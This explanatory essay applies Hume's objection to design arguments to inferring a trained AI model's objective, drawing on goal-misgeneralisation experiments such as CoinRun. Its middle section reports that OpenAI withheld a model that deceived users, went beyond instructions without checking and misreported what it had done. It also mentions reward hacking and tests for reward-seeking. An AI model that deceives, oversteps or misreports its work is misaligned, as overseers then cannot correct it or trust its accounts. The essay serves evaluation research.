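# Hume's objection to design arguments, applied to inferring an AI model's objectives from its behaviour

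## What does it mean to infer a model's objective from its behaviour?

Inferring an AI model's objective from its behaviour means watching what the model does and working out what it is trying to bring about. People make the same inference about one another. If a driver keeps circling the block, we infer that they are probably looking for a parking space. The inference is harder to check with an AI model because nobody writes the objective into it. Developers set up a training process that produces a high-scoring system, and then have to find out what objective the system has, if any. If they get this right, they can predict what the model will do in untested situations.

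The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume raised a similar problem in the philosophy of religion. He argued that even if the order of the world showed that it had a designer, it would not show what the designer was like or would do next. Whether his objection applies to AI models depends on how developers make them and how much of a model's behaviour an observer can see.

### Training by reward

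A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network takes in a description of the current situation, such as the pixels of a video game or the text of a conversation, and outputs a probability for each available action. The rule that maps situations to probabilities is called the model's policy. Someone who knew the whole policy would know how the model behaves in every situation, but would still have to work out why it behaves that way.

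Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, changes the policy by trial and error. The developers write a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. For a language model, this number often comes from a grader, which is a program or second model that scores answers. After the model acts, the training algorithm records the reward and adjusts the parameters slightly, so that actions become more probable if they led to more reward than expected and less probable if they led to less. The model then acts with the new parameters, and this cycle may run for hundreds of millions of steps. When training ends, the developers keep the parameters, and the model can keep working without anyone computing a reward.

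Training uses the reward function to favour some policies over others according to their results, but does not copy that function into the network. The network may get good results for any reason that happens to produce the right actions in the situations that came up during training.

People use the word "objective" for three different things: the reward function used in training, what the developers wanted when they wrote it, and what the trained model is trying to bring about. It is best to use "objective" only for what the trained model pursues, and to call the other two "reward" and "intention".

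Developers sometimes reward something other than what they intend. If they want a clean room and reward a robot whenever its camera shows no dirt, the robot may learn to cover its camera. But even when the reward matches the intention perfectly, the model can acquire some other objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) studies this second failure and distinguishes it from a badly chosen reward by how much reward the model earns. The robot that covers its camera earns a high reward, whereas a model whose goal has misgeneralised earns a low one in a new setting because it is competently pursuing something else.

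Sometimes the reward doesn't even make clear what the developers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent (a model that acts in an environment) to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then put it in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where the line was in the way, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Whether that was an error depends on whether the developers wanted it to find lines or yellow things, and the training reward is consistent with both.

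### When the evidence fits more than one objective

If two hypotheses about a model's objective fit everything the model has done equally well, the evidence underdetermines the objective. Sometimes more evidence can settle the question. Hypotheses are identifiable from a given kind of data if they always predict different data of that kind, so that enough of it would leave only one. If they are not identifiable, more data of the same kind will never help. The hypotheses that an observer cannot tell apart with a given kind of evidence form an equivalence class, and the most the observer can learn from that evidence is which class contains the true hypothesis.

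Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the best course of action in any situation, so it hardly matters which of the two reward functions describes the model. Langosco and colleagues, following earlier work by Amin and Singh, distinguish this from the troublesome case, in which the best actions under two reward functions are the same in every situation the observer has seen but differ in some other situation.

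Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty exact. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be two candidate objectives, written as reward functions, and let $\tau$ be a record of what the model did. Then

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid\tau)}{P(R_2\mid\tau)}=\frac{P(\tau\mid R_1)}{P(\tau\mid R_2)}\times\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

The left side gives the odds between the two objectives after the observer has seen the record. The fraction at the far right gives the observer's prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing the record. The middle fraction compares how probable the record would be under each objective. If both objectives belong to one equivalence class, the middle fraction equals 1 for any record, however long, so the observer finishes with the odds they started with. Any confidence that the model pursues $R_1$ and not $R_2$ has to come from the prior,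 for instance from knowledge of how training works.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains that many different settings of a network's parameters can fit the training data equally well but solve the problem in different ways and behave differently on new data. It concludes that standard testing cannot give enough assurance about the safety of widely deployed general systems. So the training data may not determine which objective a model acquires, and an observer may not be able to infer that objective from the model's behaviour on those data.

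### Four grades of behavioural evidence

How large the equivalence class is depends on what the observer has to go on. It helps to separate four grades of evidence:

1. A finite sample of actions: some runs of a game, some transcripts, a set of test results.
2. The full policy on training situations: the exact probability of every action in every situation that training could produce.
3. The full policy in every situation, including those that training never produced.
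4. Behaviour after an intervention: what the model does once the investigator has changed the environment or the model itself.

Evaluators have only samples of a large model's behaviour, not its full policy, even on its training situations. The idea of a full policy on those situations is still useful because it marks the limit of what more observation of the same sort could provide. More runs on training situations bring an observer closer to that policy, but no number of them will show what the model does elsewhere.

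An investigator who changes the environment but not the model's parameters sees only responses that were already part of the model's full policy. This is still useful, because no one can list what the policy does in every situation, and a well-chosen change creates a situation where rival objectives call for different actions. Changing the model itself produces a new policy, which even complete knowledge of the old one need not reveal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed language models in this way. To detect reward-seekers, which are models that do whatever they believe a grader rewards, it altered the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

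### The CoinRun experiment

The classic demonstration, now several years old, used a small network that played CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

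Write $R$ for "get the coin" and $R'$ for "get to the right-hand end". On the training levels these come to the same thing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, who later reran the experiment, put the point formally. Let $\pi^R$ be a policy that earns as much of $R$ as possible, let $E$ be the training levels and let $E'$ be levels with the coin elsewhere. Then

$$\pi^{R}|_{E}=\pi^{R'}|_{E}\quad\text{but}\quad \pi^{R}|_{E'}\neq\pi^{R'}|_{E'}.$$

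Even an observer who knew the full policy on the training situations, meaning the exact probability of every move in all 100,000 levels, could not have said whether a perfect player was trying to get the coin.

Langosco and colleagues separated the two objectives by moving the coin to random reachable places without changing the trained agent. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, dodging enemies as competently as before.

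A success rate is evidence for an objective only when compared with the rate a rival objective would produce. In the rerun, Armstrong and colleagues tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50% of levels by bumping into it. Without that comparison, an observer could easily have concluded that the agent had partly learned to pursue coins. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. They also saw the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

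Even after the coin was moved, the agent could have been trying to reach the wall at the end of the level or just to move right. Both objectives produce the same behaviour in an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which favours "move right".

Oddly, another part of the same system had learned to associate the wall with reward. Agents of this type have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and so guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and they peaked when the agent was touching the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The developers had rewarded the coin, the critic gave its highest estimates at the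 wall, and the actor went right, but no one could have seen these differences on the training levels.

Even "move right" is only the best candidate so far. Langosco and colleagues allow that other objectives might explain the behaviour, and say that a plausible one is enough for their purposes. The agent always started at the far left, so "get away from the starting point" would fit the results with the moved coin and the permeable wall equally well. To distinguish between the two objectives, someone would have to start the agent in the middle of a level. Each intervention tests one difference between objectives in the equivalence class, and the investigator has to think of that difference first.

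Changing the training levels can alter which objective the agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level then found coins anywhere. Varying the goal's position was less effective in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, even though the training reward already favoured going to the cheese itself. Training data that would let an observer distinguish two objectives therefore do not guarantee that the agent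 will learn the intended one.

### What depends on the inference

Developers now use behavioural evidence to decide whether to release far larger models. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites its report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It would also go beyond what a user had asked without checking first. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model failed to give an accurate account of what it had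 done.

These are descriptions of conduct that several objectives would produce. A model that aimed to complete its task might overstep its instructions and then conceal that it had. So might a model that aimed to get a good mark from whoever reads its report. A model with neither aim might misjudge what it was allowed to do and then misdescribe its steps by mistake. OpenAI did not need to choose among these explanations to hold the model back. Anyone who wants to repair such a model, or to predict what it would do with wider powers, has more reason to find out which explanation is right, because a remedy for honest mistakes may not prevent concealment.

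OpenAI's tests mostly sample the model's actions, sometimes under conditions arranged to bring out bad behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model, includes tests of whether the model respects restrictions and warnings, whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken, and whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, a weakness planted as bait. *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators stress-test the model. It also discusses where each method falls short.

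A model that fails such tests has visibly done something wrong, and that can be reason enough not to release it. If a model passes, we still have to infer that it will behave well everywhere else, and the CoinRun agent also had an excellent record on its training levels. OpenAI faced that inference again within two months, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covering the next Astra model, on 17 November.

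## What did Hume argue about inferring a designer?

In "Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State", section XI of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume imagined a friend defending the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus. Epicurus's accusers tell the people of Athens that he endangers public morals by denying that the gods reward the good and punish the wicked. Hume returned to the subject at greater length in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, which has three main speakers. Cleanthes thinks that observing the world proves the existence of a God with a mind something like ours. Philo is a sceptic, and Demea is an orthodox believer who holds that God is beyond human understanding.

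According to Millican's introduction to his online edition of *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Hume wrote most of the book in 1751–2 and was still revising it in 1776, shortly before he died. Friends had persuaded him not to publish anything so controversial. Hume's nephew published it in 1779.

### The design argument and two ways to attack it

Cleanthes presents the design argument in Part II of the *Dialogues*. The world, he says, is "one great machine" made up of countless smaller machines, whose parts fit together with astonishing accuracy. Throughout nature means suit ends, as they do in the things people make. His reasoning goes like this:

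1. The world resembles the products of human design, because its parts suit their ends.
2. Similar effects have similar causes.
3. So the cause of the world resembles a human mind, though with much larger faculties.

Cleanthes takes this to prove two things at once: that there is a designer, and that the designer is something like us.

Philo first attacks the resemblance between the universe and things people make. When we see a house, we are certain that it had a builder, because we have seen builders produce houses. The universe is so unlike a house that we can only guess at a similar cause. An analogy gets weaker with every difference between the cases. Once we have found that blood circulates in some people, we don't doubt that it circulates in others. If we had found it only in frogs and fishes, we could presume the same of people but not be sure. Philo says that people who inferred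 from the circulation of blood in animals that sap circulates in plants turned out to be mistaken. He also thinks it rash to judge the whole universe by the small part we know, just as we can't learn how a man comes into being by watching a hair grow.

Cleanthes answers this with two imagined cases. In the first, a voice from the clouds speaks to every nation at once, each in its own language, and gives wise instruction. It is unlike any human voice, yet he argues that nobody would attribute it to the wind. In the second, books reproduce like plants, yet nobody who followed the reasoning in one could doubt that it came originally from something like a mind. The narrator of the *Dialogues* noticed that Philo was "a little embarrassed and confounded" by this.

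Hume's second objection applies even if Cleanthes wins that exchange, and it is the one that bears on inferring a model's objective. It concerns what else we are entitled to conclude once we grant that there is a designer. In the *Enquiry*, Hume's Epicurus begins by declining to examine the design argument, saying he will "allow it to be as solid as my antagonists and accusers can desire". He then argues that it gives his accusers nothing they can use.

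### What the work leaves open about its maker

Epicurus's basic rule is that we must proportion a cause to its effect. We may credit the cause with whatever it needed to produce what we see, but with nothing more. For example, if a ten-ounce body rises on a pair of scales, the weight on the other side must exceed ten ounces, but this "can never afford a reason that it exceeds a hundred", since eleven ounces would lift the body just as five hundred would.

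Hume has Epicurus say that we may ascribe to the cause only qualities "exactly sufficient" for the effect. This rule limits what we have reason to believe about the cause, not what the cause may be like. Epicurus freely allows that the divinity may have attributes "which we have never seen exerted", and objects only when people treat that possibility as something they have reason to believe. The phrase "exactly sufficient" can sound as if we should believe that the counterweight is barely over ten ounces, but that belief would be as unfounded as the belief that it is over a hundred. Epicurus's argument doesn't need the stronger claim that the cause has no further qualities.

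Hume applies this rule to divine justice. If the world shows signs of a power that rewards the good and punishes the bad, then justice has already been done, and we have no grounds for expecting more of it in an afterlife. If the world shows no such signs, we have no grounds for calling the gods just. And if it shows some justice but not full justice, we may ascribe to the gods only as much as we see. In Part V of the *Dialogues*, Philo uses the same rule to deny that a finite world could prove an infinite God.

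Hume also questions whether we can tell if the world is perfect, because we judge how good something is by comparing it with other things of its kind. His character Philo gives the example of a peasant who hears the *Aeneid*, Virgil's Latin epic, but who "had never seen any other production". The peasant could not say whether the poem was faultless or how it ranked among the works of human wit. We have seen only one world, so we are no better placed to judge it.

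Someone who had proved on other grounds that the world's author was perfect could attribute the world's apparent flaws to our limited understanding. Cleanthes has no such proof. He infers the author from the world, so he has to count its flaws as real. In the *Enquiry*, Epicurus makes a similar complaint about people who blame the world's evils on the stubbornness of matter. They assume that the gods are good, then use that assumption to explain away the evidence against it.

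Philo argues that even a perfect work would not prove that its maker was gifted. The carpenter who built an excellent ship may be "a stupid mechanic, who imitated others", copying an art that had improved slowly over many generations of trial and error. Philo suggests that worlds may have been made in a similar way, with many "botched and bungled" before this one. Anyone who infers from the ship that the carpenter is a genius credits him with what generations of shipbuilders learned, and will expect too much of him when a customer orders an unfamiliar kind of vessel.

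Philo then uses the scales to argue that the world may have had more than one maker. When a body rises on one side, we know that a weight on the other side balances it, even if we can't see the weight. But we can't tell whether that weight is "an aggregate of several distinct bodies" or "one uniform united mass". Many people join together to build a ship or a city, so several deities might have joined together to make a world.

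Philo accepts that we shouldn't suppose more causes than we need, but says that this principle doesn't apply to the question of whether there were several designers. If we had already established that one being had every attribute needed to make a universe, a second would be unnecessary. But we are still asking whether one being has all those attributes or several beings have some each, and the principle can't settle that. Philo thinks experience may favour several. By analogy, if a weight is much greater than any we have ever found in a single body, it more probably belongs to several bodies. In Part VI, he recalls the ancient Greek belief in 30,000 gods and says that a society of deities is as explicable as one deity with all their powers.

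### Why such a maker predicts nothing new

People who infer a designer usually want to infer something further, such as an afterlife in which the good are rewarded. Hume describes this as climbing from the universe up to Jupiter, then coming back down to infer some new effect worthy of him. He uses the painter Zeuxis to show why the second step fails. From one of Zeuxis's pictures we can safely conclude that he had the talent and taste it displays, but not that he was also a sculptor or an architect.

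In a note to this section, known as note M, Hume offers a general maxim that if we know a cause only by certain effects, we cannot infer new effects from it. To produce the new effects as well, the cause would need qualities that were different from those behind the known effects, superior to them, or wider in their operation. The known effects give us no evidence of these further qualities, because the cause could have produced those effects without them.

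Hume rejects the reply that the cause needs no extra qualities because the same energy could go on acting. He calls this "a very arbitrary supposition", because all our knowledge of the cause comes from the effects we have seen, and they contain no trace of what it will do at another place or time.

Epicurus therefore calls the inferred designer useless as well as uncertain. If virtue has usually brought more peace of mind than vice, he expects it to go on doing so, but he bases this on experience. Adding a designer gives him no further reason to expect it, because everything he knows about the designer comes from that same experience.

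### Cleanthes's answer, and order without design

At the end of Part V, Hume has Philo list some possibilities that Cleanthes can't exclude. The world may be the first attempt of "some infant deity" who abandoned it in embarrassment. It may be the work of an inferior deity whose superiors laugh at it. Or its maker may have grown old and died, leaving it to run on by itself. Someone who reasons as Cleanthes does may be entitled to say that the universe had a designer of some sort, but "cannot ascertain one single circumstance" beyond that.

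Cleanthes rejects all these suppositions, though they don't alarm him. He is pleased that however freely Philo uses his imagination, "you never get rid of the hypothesis of design in the universe". He regards that concession as "a sufficient foundation for religion".

This is a fair defence of the bare claim that there is a designer, since every one of Philo's stories so far has included at least one. But it doesn't answer the objection, which granted a designer from the beginning. Demea notices this immediately, and in the opening lines of Part VI he asks what trust anyone could place in a deity who may be one or many, perfect or imperfect, dead or alive. He says the theory has become useless for "all the purposes of life".

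Philo then questions the concession too. In Parts VI to VIII he proposes several sources of order other than a designer's plan:

- The world may be an animal, with the Deity as its soul.
- It may have grown like a plant, from a seed that another world shed. A tree passes on its order to the next tree "without knowing the order", so order can come from something that never planned it. We also see reason arise from generation every day, and we never see generation arise from reason.
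- It may have come about by chance. If a finite amount of matter keeps moving for long enough, it will sooner or later fall into an arrangement that maintains itself. Such an arrangement will last, and its parts will look as though someone had fitted them together.

Cleanthes objects that the last hypothesis explains too little, because nature contains many conveniences that survival doesn't require. People could have survived with one eye, for example, and without camels or magnets. Philo admits that his hypothesis is incomplete, but he thinks that every theory on the subject has equally serious difficulties and that the only reasonable course is to suspend judgement. Similarly, behaviour that looks purposeful in a trained model may not come from an objective.

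### The footprint and the half-finished building

The narrator of the *Enquiry* offers two counterexamples to Epicurus's speech. If you see a half-finished building surrounded by heaps of brick, stone and mortar, you infer that someone designed it and that the builders will soon finish it. If you find a single human footprint on the shore, you infer that a man walked past and that his other foot also left a print, which the sand or the tide has wiped out. In both cases you infer a cause from its effect, and then infer further effects from that cause. The narrator asks why we shouldn't also treat the world as a half-finished building and expect its completion in some other place or time.

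Hume has the friend accept both inferences and explain why they work. Man is a being "whom we know by experience". We know people's motives and plans, and we know that their inclinations are connected, so when we discover one of a man's intentions we can often infer another. By itself, the footprint proves only that something of that shape pressed into the sand. We infer a second foot because we know what human bodies are like. That inference draws on "a hundred other experiences and observations", even though it feels like a single step. We could not reason this way if we knew man only from the one work in front of us.

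The friend argues that we know the Deity only by his works, and that he is "a single being in the universe, not comprehended under any species or genus", so we have no others of his kind to learn from. He thinks people overlook this because they unknowingly put themselves in the Deity's place and assume that he will do what they would think reasonable.

Hume didn't put this in terms of probabilities, but they make it easier to see what knowledge of a kind contributes. Let $E$ be the work we have seen and $N$ some new effect. Let $C_1, C_2, \dots$ be the possible makers, and suppose that each of them would have produced $E$ with the same probability. Then

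$$P(N\mid E)=\sum_i P(N\mid C_i,E)\,P(C_i).$$

The first factor in each term is the probability that this maker would also produce the new effect. The second is our prior probability for this maker, which the work leaves unchanged because it is no more evidence for one maker than for another. So our prediction depends entirely on what we already believed about possible makers. Those beliefs have a good basis in the footprint case, since we know that nearly everyone who leaves such prints has two feet, but Hume argues that they have no basis in the case of the Deity.

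The narrator ends by proposing a doubt of his own, "without insisting on it", about whether we can ever know a cause only by its effect. We infer one thing from another when we have repeatedly found things of those two kinds together. He doesn't see how we could infer anything about the cause of an effect that was entirely singular and belonged to no known kind.

*Hume's Logical Objection to the Argument From Design* (1992) treats the uniqueness of the universe as an objection in its own right, enough to prevent any conclusion about the universe's origin. It finds the same objection in Part II of the *Dialogues*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Religion* contrasts the universe with a house. We have seen many houses and builders, and have repeatedly found them together, but we have seen only part of one universe and have never seen anything make one.

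This doubt causes trouble for both sides. If the world is unlike everything else, the accusers can't infer a designer at all, and Epicurus has conceded too much. If the world is similar enough to other things to support the inference, then its cause has something in common with causes we know, and we may learn more about it from them than Epicurus allows. Either way, what we can infer depends on whether we have studied other causes of the same kind. In Part II, Philo asks Cleanthes, "Have worlds ever been formed under your eye?" If they have, he says, Cleanthes should cite that experience as evidence.

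### How this differs from the problem of induction

Hume is better known for the more general problem of induction, the question of what justifies us in expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. He gives his fullest account of it in section IV of the *Enquiry*. Millican notes in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction* that scholars still disagree even about what Hume was trying to prove there.

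The problem of induction applies to every inference from experience, including the inference from one footprint to another, but the objection about the designer takes such inferences for granted. Epicurus calls experience "the great standard" by which we all regulate our conduct, and Hume's friend relies on it to explain why the footprint differs from the world. So we can't dismiss the objection as scepticism about everything. Even someone with no doubts about induction can't tell whether the hidden counterweight is one body or two.

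Note M makes the distinction less clear. If the note means that it is always arbitrary to suppose a cause will go on acting as it has, then we can't predict anything, and Hume's own exception for human beings fails too. The note makes more sense if it is about causes we know only from a single set of effects. We have seen fires go on burning and builders go on building, so we have evidence about how long those kinds of causes keep acting, but we have no such evidence about a maker of worlds.

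The CoinRun agent illustrates both kinds of inference. An observer who had watched it play many training levels could have correctly predicted, by simple induction, that it would run right in the next one. The same observer might have inferred that the agent was trying to get the coin, and would therefore follow the coin if someone moved it. That prediction would have been wrong, and it relies on the kind of inference Epicurus warns against, from an effect to a cause and back to a new effect.

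### What Hume himself believed

Hume gave all these speeches to characters, and the narrator of the *Enquiry* says that he can't approve of many of his friend's principles. Readers usually take Philo to speak for Hume in the *Dialogues*, but in Part XII Philo appears to change sides, accepting that the cause of order in the universe probably bears "some remote analogy to human intelligence". In the last lines of the book, the young narrator judges that Cleanthes came closest to the truth.

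As he was dying, Hume added to the manuscript a passage in which Philo says that the rotting of a turnip probably also bears "some remote analogy" to human thought. The phrase "remote analogy" occurs nowhere else in Hume's writings, so Millican thinks Hume meant us to read the two passages together. If so, Philo has conceded almost nothing, and Hume was close to being an atheist.

Scholars disagree about what Hume himself believed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view over the past century has been that he was a sceptic who endorsed neither theism nor atheism. Some scholars think he accepted a designer with very few definite attributes. The encyclopedia article leans towards calling him an atheist, though not a dogmatic one. His argument about the designer doesn't depend on which view is right, since someone who firmly believes in a designer can still accept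 it.

### The same questions about a trained model

The table matches each part of Hume's argument to a question about a trained model. Hume was writing about the universe, and the commentators named above don't discuss AI, so the comparison is this report's own. The order of the world corresponds to the model's observed behaviour. The designer corresponds to whatever in the model produces that behaviour, not to the company that trained the model, about which we have plenty of other evidence.

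| Hume's point | His example | Question about a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| We must proportion the cause to the effect | A ten-ounce body rises, so the counterweight exceeds ten ounces, but we can't tell by how much | How strong is the objective? A model that keeps a rule when it has little to gain by breaking it might break it for a larger gain. |
| We can't infer perfection | A peasant has heard no poem but the *Aeneid* | How competent is the model? Its score on a task means little until we know how other systems score. |
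| The workman may not deserve the credit | A ship's carpenter copied what others had worked out | Where does the skill come from? The model may have solved the problem or reproduced a solution from its training data. |
| We can't infer the number of causes | A hidden counterweight may be one body or several | How many objectives does the model have? Several together might produce the same behaviour as one. |
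| We can't infer new effects from a cause that we know only by its effects | A picture by Zeuxis doesn't show whether he was also a sculptor | What will the model do in situations unlike any in which we have observed it? |

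## How have defenders of the design argument replied?

Some defenders of the design argument reply to Hume that we can infer something about the maker's character from the order of the world. Others accept that many kinds of maker could have produced that order, but argue that a single designer is more probable than the alternatives.

### Paley's single, benevolent maker

In *Natural Theology* (1802), published twenty-three years after Hume's *Dialogues*, the English clergyman William Paley tried to infer the maker's character from the thing made. He says that if we found a watch on a heath, we would see that its parts "are framed and put together for a purpose" and conclude that it had a maker. He finds the same signs of design in the eye.

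The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* argues that Paley used the watch to work out how we recognise design in general, and then applied the same reasoning to the eye. Readers usually take Paley's argument as an analogy between nature and machines, which is what Philo attacked. Paley thought that even someone who had never seen a watch made would infer a watchmaker. If so, he doesn't need the experience of houses and builders that Philo demanded.

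Paley then argues that the maker is a person, because only a person can contrive things, and that his powers are equal to the size and number of his works. He concludes that there is one maker because nature follows a uniform plan, in which the same gravitation makes a stone fall and keeps the moon in its orbit. He also concludes that the maker is good, because most contrivances benefit the creatures that have them and because animals feel more pleasure than they need. For example, hunger alone would make an animal eat, yet its food also tastes pleasant.

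The argument for unity assumes that a single plan needs a single planner. That would be reasonable if several makers would each have followed a different plan, but makers who had agreed on a plan would produce the same uniformity as a single maker. Paley more or less admits this when he says that the argument goes "no further than to a unity of counsel", which Philo's society of deities could also have had.

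The argument for goodness works only if we can tell what a contrivance is for before we know what its maker wanted. Paley counts a snake's venom as a benefit because it helps the snake defend itself and catch prey. Someone who thought the maker cared mainly about mice would count it as a harm. Even a clear benefit shows goodwill only if the maker gave it for the creature's own sake, since a farmer may also provide comfort to pigs he is fattening for slaughter.

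### Swinburne's inference to the best explanation

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne claims less for the argument than Paley did. In *The Argument from Design* (1968), he accepts that it doesn't by itself show that the designer is all-powerful, all-knowing or good. He defends only the inference to a very powerful, free and rational agent without a body.

Paley relied mainly on order in space, such as the arrangement of parts in an eye, and Darwin later explained how natural processes could produce it. Swinburne begins instead with order in time, meaning that things keep obeying simple laws of nature. Scientists explain a law by deriving it from a more general one, so they can't explain the most general laws this way. He says the only other kind of explanation we know is the free choice of a rational agent. People produce regularities in time when they sing or dance, so he argues that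 we may suppose a much more powerful agent produces the laws of nature.

This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. Swinburne compares it to the inference that gases consist of particles. Billiard balls press on the sides of a box when they hit them, and a gas presses on its container in a similar way, so we infer that the gas consists of things like billiard balls, only much smaller. We suppose that the hidden cause resembles the known one except where the evidence requires a difference, and each difference weakens the inference. Physicists once inferred that an elastic solid, the aether, carried light, but they had to give it so many peculiar properties that the case for it became very weak.

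Swinburne uses such examples against Hume's rule that we may credit a cause only with what it needed to produce the effect. A scientist who followed the rule could say only that the cause was something able to produce the effect, which "would not add an iota to our knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same criticism. Newton observed only a tiny part of the universe but concluded that all matter everywhere attracts all other matter.

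This works against the strictest form of the rule. But Newton's extra claim let astronomers predict the behaviour of bodies they had not yet studied, and they could check those predictions. Doore (1980), defending Hume in *The Argument From Design*, suggests that any further characteristics we attribute to a hidden cause should help to explain or predict something in other cases. This more moderate rule allows molecules and gravitation, but still excludes any quality of a designer that makes no difference to what we could observe.

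Swinburne replies to the complaint that the universe is one of a kind by arguing that everything is unique under some descriptions and not under others. The universe, for example, is a number of material bodies in empty space, and so is the solar system. Cosmologists also reach well-tested conclusions about the universe as a whole. This is a good reply to anyone who says we can infer nothing about a unique object, but it leaves the designer only as credible as the resemblance between laws of nature and human actions. Swinburne agrees that "everything turns on" that resemblance, and he declines to assess it. Doore points out that human actions such as songs and dances stop and start, whereas laws of nature operate all the time.

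The change of evidence also lets Swinburne reject some of the makers on Philo's list. A dead god could have left animals behind, but couldn't be keeping the laws going today. A god with a body could act on the rest of the universe only through laws he didn't control, and the hypothesis was meant to explain those laws. Both points assume that laws need an agent to sustain them from moment to moment. If a maker could set them up once and leave, he could have died since, as Philo suggested.

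Critics have also objected to the step from "science can't explain it" to "an agent did it". Doore reports that Olding, who replied to Swinburne in 1971, rejected the argument mainly because it assumes dualism, here the view that a person's free choice is a different kind of cause from anything physical. Swinburne says he assumes this until someone shows otherwise. Doore thinks the most important objections hold even if dualism is true.

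### One designer or many

Swinburne has two arguments against Philo's suggestion of several gods, and they work quite differently.

He argues first that several gods would have left different workmanship in different places, as builders do in the houses of a city. Gravity might weaken with the square of distance in one region and slightly less steeply in another, but we find the same law everywhere. This is a proper appeal to evidence, but it counts only against gods who work independently, not against gods who cooperate. Doore argues that a committee of finite gods is as reasonable a hypothesis as one all-knowing planner, and adds that this universe shows many signs of a committee's work.

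Swinburne also appeals to the rule that we should suppose as few things as possible. A detective, for example, should assume one murderer until the evidence requires two. Philo had said that this rule couldn't settle whether there was one designer or several, because we don't yet know whether any single being has enough power to make a world. Swinburne replies that the rule applies whether or not we know that.

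The detective example offers questionable support, though, because detectives know a great deal about murders, including how often people commit them alone. With the same sort of experience of buildings, they would assume that a cathedral had many builders. Doore also denies that the rule is about numbers. Nobody objects to atomic theory because it involves trillions of atoms. People would object if it involved more *kinds* of particle than the facts require, and a thousand gods could all be of one kind.

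Supposing fewer gods also means attributing more to each, since a lone designer needs all the power that a committee could share. Swinburne later answered that unlimited power is simpler than any large but limited amount. Miller (2016), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, sets out other philosophers' objections to this claim. Casurella, in *Hume's Scepticism vs. Swinburne's Inference*, argues that Swinburne has yet to show why infinite properties should count as simpler than finite ones that could equally well produce the universe.

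Casurella offers a rival hypothesis, that a super-alien from another dimension may have sneezed, and that such sneezes always produce an orderly universe. Like the God hypothesis, this one involves only one being and predicts the order. Casurella contrasts it with the case of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and could then look for with a telescope. We have no similar way to check on gods or aliens outside the universe, so Casurella concludes that we have no rational basis for saying which is more likely. That conclusion is stronger than the example supports, since many people would say that the special law about sneezes makes the alien less probable. They couldn't cite the order as a reason, though, because the alien hypothesis explains it perfectly.

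### Is simplicity evidence?

Bayes's rule shows where simplicity enters the argument. Given the order we see in the world, the odds of one designer against a committee equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of that order under each hypothesis.

Suppose the observed order has a probability of 0.6 whether there was one designer or a committee, and we start out thinking one designer three times as probable as a committee. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.6, or 1, so the odds remain 3 to 1. A thousand further instances of order, each with a probability of 0.6 under both hypotheses, would leave the odds unchanged. Someone who started at 1 to 3 would stay there too, so this evidence would never bring us closer to agreement about the number of designers.

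Swinburne (2010), in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, gives four criteria for a probable explanation: it should make the evidence probable, fit our background knowledge, be simple, and not claim too much. He says that simplicity and the amount claimed are internal to a hypothesis, and so affect only its prior probability, before we consider the evidence. Simplicity is therefore an assumption that we bring to the evidence, and we need good reason to make it.

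As an illustration, Swinburne imagines three pages of a philosophical argument, in similar handwriting, found in an ancient library. One hypothesis is that a single philosopher wrote them. The other is that three philosophers with similar handwriting independently wrote the same argument, and only page one of the first copy, page two of the second and page three of the third survived. He says that both hypotheses predict the pages equally well, and that we prefer the first because it has fewer writers. But we know how rarely three people write alike, think of the same argument and leave complementary pages. That knowledge could explain our preference without any general rule in favour of small numbers.

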